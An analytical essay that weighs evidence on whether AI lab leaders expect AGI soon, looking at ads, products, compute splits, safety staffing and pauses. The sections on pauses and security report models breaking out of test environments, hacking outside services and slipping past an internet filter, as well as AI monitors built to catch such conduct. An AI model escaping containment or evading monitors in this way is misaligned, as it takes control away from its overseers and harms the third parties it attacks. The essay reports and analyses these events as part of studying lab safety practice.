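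Ads could still help fund research indirectly, by attracting investors. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes the early ad tests as designed to impress potential investors, who may pay today for profits they expect in 2030. OpenAI can then spend their money on research before the ads bring in those profits.

A different reply is that users supply data. OpenAI says ads help keep a free version of ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week, and their conversations could help improve its models. But the billionth user's conversations probably add little to what a model could learn from the first hundred million users.

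Ads also make sense as a hedge for OpenAI's much larger bet, its more than $700 billion of computing contracts.

Finally, most people who sell ads could not do AI research anyway. This is a better defense of advertising than of Sora, because showing an ad beside an answer takes very little extra computing, while generating video takes a lot. Separate teams also compete for the same managers. Thurrott's *OpenAI is killing its Sora video generator* reports that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, admitted in an internal note that spreading work across too many apps "has been slowing us down".

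### A likelihood ratio for advertising

Suppose a company has a billion users, most of whom pay nothing, and loses tens of billions of dollars a year. If its leaders expected only ordinary software growth for the next twenty years, it would almost certainly sell ads, so a probability of 0.9 seems right. If they expected transformative AI within a few years, they would be somewhat less interested in a business that takes years to build, but they would still need investors and a hedge in case they were wrong, so 0.7 seems reasonable. The ratio of 0.7 to 0.9 is 0.78, so seeing the company sell ads would lower an observer's probability of short timelines from 50 to 44 percent.

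Someone who finds Newport persuasive might put the probability that a believer would act this way at 0.4, which would lower the observer's estimate to 31 percent. They would then have to explain why a believer short of money would choose to earn nothing from a billion free users. Defenders might put the probability at 0.85, which gives 49 percent, but that figure leaves out the demand on attention that Simo described.

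The estimate applies only to companies in OpenAI's position. Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, so it has much less to gain from ads, whatever it believes about transformative AI.

### Google's own advertising

Hassabis was criticizing a rival, and he works for Google, which earns most of its money from ads. If advertising shows that a company doesn't expect AGI soon, Google's ads should count against his forecast in October that AGI was two to three years away, but only slightly, because Google built its ad business long before that forecast and he doesn't run it. OpenAI should get similar allowances for its circumstances.

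According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, he distinguished search engines, which people use with a clear purpose, from assistants, which are supposed to work on the user's behalf. He argued that ads in an assistant could therefore damage trust. This is a good reason to keep ads out of a chatbot, but it applies equally whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060, so it can't support his suggestion that ads reveal a company's timeline.

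Google's executives have denied having plans for ads in its Gemini app. Its vice president of global ads did so in December 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads*. When Kantrowitz mentioned a report that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis replied, "We have no current plans. That's all I can say" (Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*). He could say this truthfully and still approve ads a month later. Alphabet can also afford to keep Gemini free of ads for years, so the absence of ads is almost no evidence of what anyone there believes.

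In the same interview, Hassabis said he was personally working on smart glasses, another consumer product. He also described his job as making sure that Google wins "either way", whether or not an AI bubble bursts. He was openly describing a hedge, and Altman could defend ChatGPT's ads the same way.

### Sora, Atlas and a speaker

OpenAI has since closed two of the products that critics cited.

| Product | Launch | Outcome | Reason OpenAI gave |
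|---|---|---|---|
| Sora video app | September 2025 | Closure announced March 24, 2026 | To focus its staff and computing power |
| Atlas web browser | October 21, 2025 | Set to stop working August 9, 2026 | Its functions moved into ChatGPT and Codex |
| Home speaker | Planned for 2027 | In development | Not applicable |

Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store, but its downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI cited growing demand for computing and said that the research team would now simulate the physical world to help develop robots.

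If launching Sora suggested that OpenAI doubted its forecasts, closing it to free up chips should count as evidence that OpenAI believes them, but only weak evidence, because the app was already failing and had brought complaints about deepfakes. OpenAI also lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, but that is a small loss for a company that expects to burn $45 billion this year. Simo had told staff that the company would pause "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers, which any software company losing ground to Anthropic might do.

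Suppose, roughly, that a company with short timelines would launch such an app with probability 0.3 and, once downloads had fallen, close it with probability 0.7. For a company expecting ordinary growth, suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of both launching and closing the app is then 0.21 for the first company and 0.30 for the second, a ratio of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the launch alone. The evidence still supports Newport's conclusion, but more weakly than when he wrote.

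Atlas is a poor example of a cancelled product. Oreskovic (2025) reports in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* that OpenAI launched it to make ChatGPT people's starting point on the internet. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that Atlas's agent tools would move into other products. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) therefore objects to lists that count Atlas among OpenAI's dead projects. According to Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, OpenAI also intended the combined "superapp" to help it compete with Anthropic before a planned share offering.

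A browser is useful under either belief. An AI that does office work needs to log in to websites, fill out forms and download files, and engineers can learn what to fix by watching it fail at these tasks. A company that only wanted to take customers from Google would also build a browser.

OpenAI's smart speaker is harder to explain. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware company, for $6.5 billion. The resulting device will cost more than $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). Horne (2026) describes it in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* as a device with no screen that people can move around the home. It will not ship before February 2027, according to court filings. The company is also developing a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors'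 *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

If OpenAI earned $100 on each speaker, it would have to sell 65 million of them to recover the price of io, which would take years. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2028 should have doubted that there was time, unless they thought people would still want such a device afterward. People might well want one, since even a superhuman assistant needs a microphone and a camera. So the purchase, like a long computing contract, depends on beliefs about both when AI will transform the economy and what will still be in demand afterward. If a believer would make the purchase with probability 0.4 and a doubter with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.67.

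### A deadline for an automated researcher

If a company expects AGI soon, we can predict its research goals more precisely than its products. People who expect AGI soon usually expect AI to be able to do AI research first, because that might greatly speed up progress. OpenAI set deadlines of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In September it said it had met the first.

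Two months later OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates what share of research tasks OpenAI's agents finished without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users.

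Whether this performance is intern-level depends on what one expects of interns. An employee who finished fewer than half of such tasks alone would disappoint many managers, but plenty of human interns need help. OpenAI set the goal and also judged whether it had been met, so its September announcement is weaker evidence than the success rates.

The agents' odds of completing these tasks nearly tripled in seven months, from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the agents will complete about 92 percent of the tasks by March 2028.

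Even that might not be enough for an automated researcher. A month-long project could contain 50 such tasks in a row. If each had to succeed on the first attempt, an agent with a 92 percent success rate would finish only 1 or 2 percent of projects, while one with a 99 percent rate would finish about 60 percent. But agents can check their work and try again, so the requirement is less strict, and their ability to notice their own mistakes may matter as much as their error rate.

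The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. As researchers learn what the agents do well and assign more of it, success could rise without any improvement in the models. Success could also stay flat while the models improve, if researchers give them harder work. Running the same set of tasks in March and October would separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks.

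The goal is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's leaders expect rapid progress, especially since the company has published unflattering results while pursuing it. But it is still only a statement, and it helps attract researchers and investors. If a company with short timelines would do all this with probability 0.5, and one expecting ordinary growth with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 in favor of short timelines.

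OpenAI's spending on the effort is limited evidence that it expects AGI, because the spending could be worthwhile even if AGI never arrives. The company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a working year. For a researcher who costs the company $1 million a year, this pays for itself if it raises their output by 55 percent.

Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI is similar evidence. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making automated research the core of its business plan. Few software companies would do that, though any of them might use AI to write code. A claim in a prospectus is also stronger evidence than a remark at a product launch.

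### Research and customers compete for chips

How a company divides its computing power is better evidence than its goals, because a chip used for research can't also serve customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research therefore took 80 percent of the total.

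The $2.4 billion of serving costs supported $16.28 billion of revenue, or about $6.80 per dollar spent. Anthropic says it has been turning customers away for lack of capacity. If it had moved $1 billion of computing from research to those customers and earned only half the usual return, it would have gained about $3.4 billion of revenue in six months. A company that cared mainly about this year's sales would have been very tempted to do so, so Anthropic's choice to keep the computing in research resembles the cancelled project discussed earlier.

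Someone skeptical of transformative AI could still make the same choice for commercial reasons. Revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high. Revenue per dollar of serving costs therefore rose about sixfold, from about $1.10 in early 2025. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, and customers who can leave at short notice may go to whichever company has the best one. The $9.7 billion in research spending also equals 60 percent of revenue in the same half-year, but only about 29 percent of revenue in the next if the fourth quarter merely matches the third.

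Kahn also cites Anthropic's statement that it makes more than two dollars for each dollar spent on computing infrastructure. Research and serving together cost $12.1 billion, which works out to only $1.35 per dollar spent, and even the third quarter's figures give only about $1.70. The statement presumably leaves out some costs.

A probability of 0.7 for a company with short timelines and 0.35 for one expecting ordinary growth seems fair, which gives a ratio of 2. The ratio would be higher if the accounts separated training next year's commercial model from work on AI that does research. A software company needs the commercial model to keep its customers, but it could put off much of the other work.

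### Which plans separate the beliefs

The table starts from a 50 percent chance that a company's leaders have short timelines. The probabilities are judgments, as in the earlier examples.

| Item | If timelines are short | If leaders expect ordinary growth | Ratio | Chance of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: browser and desktop app | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 48% |
| OpenAI: ads in a free chatbot | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 44% |
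| OpenAI: video app, closed after six months | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 41% |
| OpenAI: home speaker for 2027 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 40% |
| OpenAI: dated goal for an automated researcher | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Anthropic: 80% of computing spent on research | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 67% |

Any growing software company with a billion users might sell ads, build a browser and try making a gadget. Critics get a strong result from these products only by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Multiplying all five of OpenAI's ratios would lower the probability of short timelines from 50 to 36 percent. But the four products share a cause, OpenAI's desire for more ways to earn money from its users before going public. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent pieces of evidence and the probability becomes 52 percent, so OpenAI's plans are almost no evidence about its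 leaders' timelines.

Choices between research and revenue should be better evidence of what a company believes, especially while chips are scarce. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of how it uses its computing power, as Anthropic has. If OpenAI's agents keep improving in 2027, the company will have to decide how to divide its chips between them and its free users, whose conversations carry the ads. A company that expected to have an automated researcher by March 2028 should be willing to miss its advertising targets to build one.

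## Safety staff, safety spending and willingness to stop

Safety researchers compete with product teams and automated researchers for the same chips. If a company says that transformative AI is near and could be catastrophic, the number of chips it gives its safety researchers is a test of both beliefs together.

### Why it takes both beliefs

A company that expected AGI in 2028 and thought it would be harmless would have little reason to fund safety research. One that feared AGI but expected it in 2070 could leave most of the work to later researchers, who will know much better what kind of system they have to make safe. Roughly,

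value of safety work today = chance AI arrives before better work replaces it × chance it causes a catastrophe × share of that risk the work removes

The table shows how much today's research would lower the overall chance of a catastrophe, assuming it would remove a tenth of the risk but will be out of date in five years. It uses the same constant yearly chance of arrival as before. The 15 percent figure falls within Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent.

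| Median arrival | If catastrophe is 15% likely | If catastrophe is 0.1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 percentage points | 0.008 points |
| 20 years | 0.24 points | 0.0016 points |

A shorter timeline makes safety work about five times as valuable, while raising the danger from 0.1 to 15 percent makes it 150 times as valuable. Safety spending is therefore mainly a test of whether leaders believe in the danger. Leaders who believe that the timeline is short and the danger is high should be willing to pay a great deal to lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. We would expect them to employ many safety researchers, guard their models closely against theft and sometimes stop work even when they would lose a lot by it.

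### Counting safety staff

The most recent count covering several companies is what the columnist Parmy Olson called a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She compared safety staffing to a rounding error. According to the website Mentat, her column counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four laboratories, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI reportedly had two or three.

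The companies publish almost nothing that would confirm or correct this. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without headcounts, and Anthropic named its teams.

Z.ai's answer also shows why the definition matters. The institute had asked companies to separate work on the safety of current products, such as stopping users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, from research on the safety of future systems. Z.ai described its ten or more people as working on the safety of current products, so it might have no one researching the safety of future systems.

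The same problem could halve or double OpenAI's share of safety staff. The company had about 4,500 employees in March, so 200 safety staff made up 4.4 percent of it. If half of the 200 worked on current products, counting only those who worked on future systems would give 2.2 percent. If researchers and engineers were half of the company, comparing all 200 with that group alone would give 8.9 percent. A critic and a defender could therefore agree on what every employee does and still reach figures that differ fourfold.

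Some comparisons are worse than this. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) emphasizes that an OpenAI team meant to keep the company true to its mission had just seven people. But one team's size is weak evidence about the other 190 or so people.

The share of a company's staff who work on safety can also fall without any of them leaving, if the company hires faster for other jobs. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's job openings in a year, and from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's. If OpenAI reached its planned 8,000 employees and still had 200 safety staff, their share would drop to 2.5 percent.

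*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications, which avoids the problem of relying on job titles. But companies have good reason to publish their safety work and keep their best methods for building powerful models secret, so this measure probably overstates how much of their research is on safety.

xAI has almost no safety staff under any reasonable definition. Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he forecasts AI smarter than any person by 2027 at the latest. If the probability of a company having almost no safety staff is 0.1 when its leader believes both claims and 0.4 when its leader does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.25. An observer who was 50 percent confident that Musk holds both beliefs would then drop to 20 percent. Musk may think that a truth-seeking AI under his own control would be safe enough, but even that plan would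 seem to need people to check that the AI was seeking the truth.

### Twenty percent of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. This is still the most specific promise any of these companies has made about safety resources.

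In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, which was a smaller promise than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be only 0.7 percent of the 2026 total. The wording also left unclear whether the team would get the 20 percent every year or spread over four years. The team did not get the promised computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left, and Fortune reported that month that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

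By early 2026 OpenAI had split its safety work between a safety systems group and an alignment group, with subteams on subjects such as detecting deception and automating alignment research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the head of safety systems left in July, the company merged safety into research under a new vice president. The merger might help safety researchers influence models during training, but it might also mean that the person responsible for safety now reports to someone whose main job is making models more capable. We could tell which effect the merger had if we knew of a case in which safety staff had delayed a launch that research leaders wanted.

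The 20 percent figure has since reappeared with a different meaning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which AI models watch other models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access. The system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference (running of models) it monitors. If monitored work made up 30 percent of OpenAI's computing, the system would add about 6 percent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it.

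That is a substantial expense, and OpenAI seems to be paying it, unlike what it pledged in 2023. But monitoring mostly protects OpenAI from what its current models might do. OpenAI's models had just broken into someone else's computers, and even a company with no fear of superintelligence would want monitoring after that.

Money for longer-term work is harder to trace. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit would invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, but this covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience". Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026 without disclosing how much went to safety. One percent of that spending was $97 million, so outsiders would learn much more from the split than from another count of job titles.

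### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute published its newest AI Safety Index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to June 3. The index's reviewers used 37 indicators. The index does not cover Microsoft.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | F |
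| xAI | F | D | F |

The last column is the most relevant because it covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Every company either did worse in this column than overall or failed both. The three companies whose leaders talk most about AGI still have the best grades. Musk's company has the widest gap between its leader's warnings and its grade.

The grades measure quality by the reviewers' standards, but a company can believe in a danger and still handle it badly. Some indicators would also look the same whatever a company believed. The institute notes that companies published fuller safety rules as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law,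 and an auditor should focus on those practices.

One of the reviewers' recommendations was that OpenAI evaluate the dangers of using a new model inside the company before its staff used it widely. That advice now looks prescient, because later that month OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out.

### Security against theft

A company that expects to build a "country of geniuses" should be anxious to prevent its theft. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without training it and can remove its safeguards. Security is also a good test of whether companies act on their beliefs because it doesn't depend on how quickly customers adopt AI. But in the study of White House commitments, companies did worst on protecting weights.

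Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable, included a series of security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied the third level to a model. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened this level about a week earlier. The level no longer required protection against theft of model weights by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process them. Greenblatt considered the reduction significant and objected that Anthropic had made it just before the level took effect.

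Anthropic had listed the change in its public record of revisions. The new text grouped these employees with attackers backed by governments, whom the third level was never meant to stop. This grouping is reasonable because it is very hard to protect files from the engineers who work with them every day. But governments and employees are also the most likely to steal something worth trillions of dollars.

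Two months earlier, Clark had listed very strict security among the measures companies might regret if timelines turned out to be long. Anthropic's decision not to go that far is therefore some evidence that it expected longer timelines or was less afraid. If a company that believed in both short timelines and serious danger would weaken its standard this way with probability 0.3, and another company would with probability 0.6, an observer's confidence that Anthropic held both beliefs would fall from 50 to 33 percent. Anthropic could reply that it was saving the strictest measures for more dangerous models, though on Amodei's forecast it did not have long to prepare them.

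### OpenAI's two pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. On August 18 OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and work on products continued.

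The pause cost OpenAI at most roughly $1.7 billion a year in revenue. The company's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year and had been tripling annually, so a two-week delay to everything behind that growth would have left revenue about 4 percent lower than otherwise. Most work continued, so the true cost was probably much smaller, although OpenAI says its new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

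The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 a research model found a gap in a filter meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such training run. OpenAI said it was still working toward full safety cases of the kind used in aviation.

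In November OpenAI described a replacement for the switch. It can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it halts the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The automatic halt is probably the bigger improvement, because a fast switch would not have helped much before staff decided to use it. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging something, and staff then had up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

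The pauses are only weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear their own technology. Any company whose software had just attacked five other companies would be tempted to stop, if only to reassure its customers and lawyers. OpenAI also faced pressure from its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. If a company with both beliefs would have paused with probability 0.9, and a company worried only about its reputation with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The first pause would then raise an observer's confidence that OpenAI holds both beliefs from 50 to 60 percent. The second pause adds little, because it had much the same causes.

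OpenAI was also more willing to delay a dangerous model than to withhold it. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI launched the model that month with extra safeguards.

### What Anthropic held back, and what it took back

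Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April. Its model Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and write working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds.

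Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales of its best model by restricting Mythos. The sacrifice was real but perhaps not large, because the company was short of computing power and could sell what it had anyway. A firm that feared only lawsuits might also have kept a hacking tool off the market. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic takes current dangers seriously, and weaker evidence of what it believes about superintelligence.

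Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. Version 3.0, from early 2026, removed that commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting replacement.

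A promise to pause was supposed to bind the company, but it did so much less than intended because the company could rewrite it when keeping it was about to become expensive. Auditors should therefore give little credit for companies' remaining pledges unless someone outside the company can enforce them.

Anthropic's statements about slowing down changed quickly. In mid-August it said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that all four of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace that same day. Both of Anthropic's positions could be right, because the report covered models it already had and Amodei was writing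 about the speed of progress. But Anthropic did not then slow down on its own. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry or not at all.

### "A lone pause would hand the lead to others"

The companies' main defense is that each is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and many of their employees accept this. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees signed in July 2026, describes the same pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

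The argument can be sound, depending on how much safer a company thinks it is than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic believes that powerful AI would be catastrophic with probability 10 percent if Anthropic built it first and 20 percent if a rival did, and that each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 15 percent. Now suppose a long pause would cut the risk from Anthropic's own AI to 5 percent but let its rivals gain ground. The pause lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a rival getting there first stays below 67 percent. If Anthropic thought its rivals' AI would be catastrophic with probability 40 percent, the limit would be 57 percent. If it thought its rivals were as careful as it was before the pause, it should pause no matter how far behind it fell.

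The defense works only for a company that is safer than its competitors, which cannot be true of every company. Anthropic has the strongest case because it received the highest grade in the index, while xAI, which received an F, would struggle to make the same argument.

This defense also excuses only a refusal to pause for long. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months and still released one of the world's best models in between. The defense also makes weak security harder to excuse, because a company that fears losing its lead should be especially afraid of someone stealing its technology.

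Self-interest could also explain why a company wants everyone to slow down together, since a company in the lead would like its rivals to slow down whether or not it thinks AI is dangerous. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. A lead doesn't explain why OpenAI and Musk responded favorably, though they may have wanted time to catch up.

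The details of the proposals should help separate these explanations. The Future of Life Institute complained in July that the companies had called for restraint without saying what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In November, Amodei proposed a law with five main elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them one by one. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It would also limit how fast companies could let AI improve AI, and slow frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, and states to be free to pass stricter laws.

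The limit on AI improving AI is the most telling part of the proposal, because Mowshowitz reads AI improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to propose restricting what it says it needs to win. But a company risks little by proposing a law until Congress is close to passing it. If a bill like this comes to a vote, Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence than the essay.

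OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed threshold, starting with whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass, so the requirements could be strict or lenient.

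### "AI will do the safety research"

The companies' other defense is that they need few safety researchers now because AI will soon do most safety research. If that is right, today's research will be out of date sooner than the five years assumed above, and a staff share of 3 or 4 percent would not necessarily show a lack of concern. The idea is an old one at OpenAI, where the superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on a great deal of computing power. That is why the promised chips mattered so much.

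A company relying on this plan should therefore give its safety staff a lot of computing power, even if there are few of them. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $550,000 of AI a year at list prices. If each of its 200 safety staff used that much, the total would be $110 million, or 0.3 percent of the company's 2026 revenue. Safety staff would have to use many times more AI than their colleagues for it to make up for their small numbers. OpenAI has not published how much of its agents' time goes to safety.

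The plan also depends on AI becoming good at safety research before it becomes dangerous. This year's incidents are a little discouraging. OpenAI's models had hacked five outside services by July, yet in October its agents still could not finish half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Breaking out of a test environment is far from a catastrophe, and the same skill can help with defense. OpenAI now uses models to search its own barriers for gaps. But it is much easier to check whether a model has found a gap than whether a more capable model has goals its makers would approve of, and AI that can find gaps may not be able to check those goals in time.

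## Court records, resignations and staff surveys

Emails, diaries and the accounts of people who quit can be more direct evidence of beliefs than contracts, pay and staffing. The largest public collection of such material about an AI company comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by straying from its nonprofit mission. He sought $134 billion in damages (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have sole control (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

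After 11 days of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because the claims failed on timing, the outcome doesn't show whose account of the founders' motives was right.

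The documents are more useful. A list on the website techyes mentions emails between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, entries from Brockman's diary, and texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The table compares some of the founders' private statements with public ones by them or OpenAI. Some of the private messages come from court filings, and OpenAI released others in its defense.

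| Writer | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2015: humanity will almost certainly develop AI, so someone other than Google should do it first | February 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
| Sutskever | January 2016: OpenAI should share less of its science as it gets closer to building AI | December 2015: OpenAI will strongly encourage its researchers to publish |
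| Sutskever | July 2017: an overnight experiment could have a real chance of producing AGI in as little as four years, but finding the right algorithm would take two to four more | November 2018: AGI in the near term is a serious possibility |
| Brockman | November 2017: saying that OpenAI is committed to being a nonprofit would be a lie if it changed form three months later | December 2015: as a nonprofit, OpenAI aims to benefit everyone rather than shareholders |
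| Musk | February 2018: OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, which could pay for it | February 2018: he is leaving because of a conflict with his role at Tesla |

Sutskever's July 2017 email is the closest thing here to a private timeline. It implies AGI between about 2023 and 2025, which is bolder than what he said in public the next year. Critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating would expect his public statements to be the bolder ones. In the same email, he predicted that AI would completely solve robotics by 2020, which was badly wrong.

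But Sutskever was writing to persuade Musk to pay for much more hardware. Suppose someone who expected AGI soon would write such an email with probability 0.3, and someone who thought AGI was decades away but needed the money would write it with probability 0.1. The ratio of 3 would raise an observer's confidence that Sutskever meant it from 50 to 75 percent. If he had written the same words in a diary, with nobody to persuade, the doubter's probability might be 0.02, and the observer's confidence would rise to 94 percent.

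The private and public statements of OpenAI's founders differ most clearly on openness, the company's legal form and who would control it. The founders seem to have been more candid about AGI than about how they would run the company. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They would have had less reason to worry about this if they had thought of AGI as just a story for donors, although people also fight over ordinary companies and may use whatever argument sounds noblest.

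In the same email, Altman's co-founders asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation. If they were unsure of his motives, an outsider should be cautious about inferring them from a contract.

In 2017 Brockman asked himself in his diary what would get him to $1 billion. The entry shows something about what he wanted, which an auditor usually has to assume. It doesn't show that he doubted AGI, since someone can want to be rich and also expect AGI soon. The founders also had another reason to seek profits. O'Brien observes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) that Musk and Altman agreed that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without billions of dollars a year. Greed and a sincere belief in AGI would both have led OpenAI to become a for-profit company, so the change is poor evidence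 of either.

The emails also show that in November 2015 Musk urged OpenAI to announce $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave $38 million, less than 4 percent of the announced sum.

### How lawyers choose exhibits

Suppose a founder has written 1,000 messages about the company's mission. A sincere founder might sound cynical in 20 of them, as a joke or after a bad day, and an insincere founder in 100. A lawyer who wants 15 cynical messages can find them in either case. So a list of 15 is almost no evidence of whether the founder is sincere, though the proportion of cynical messages in the full archive would be quite good evidence. OpenAI's lawyers could reply with nobler messages, but they would have chosen those just as carefully.

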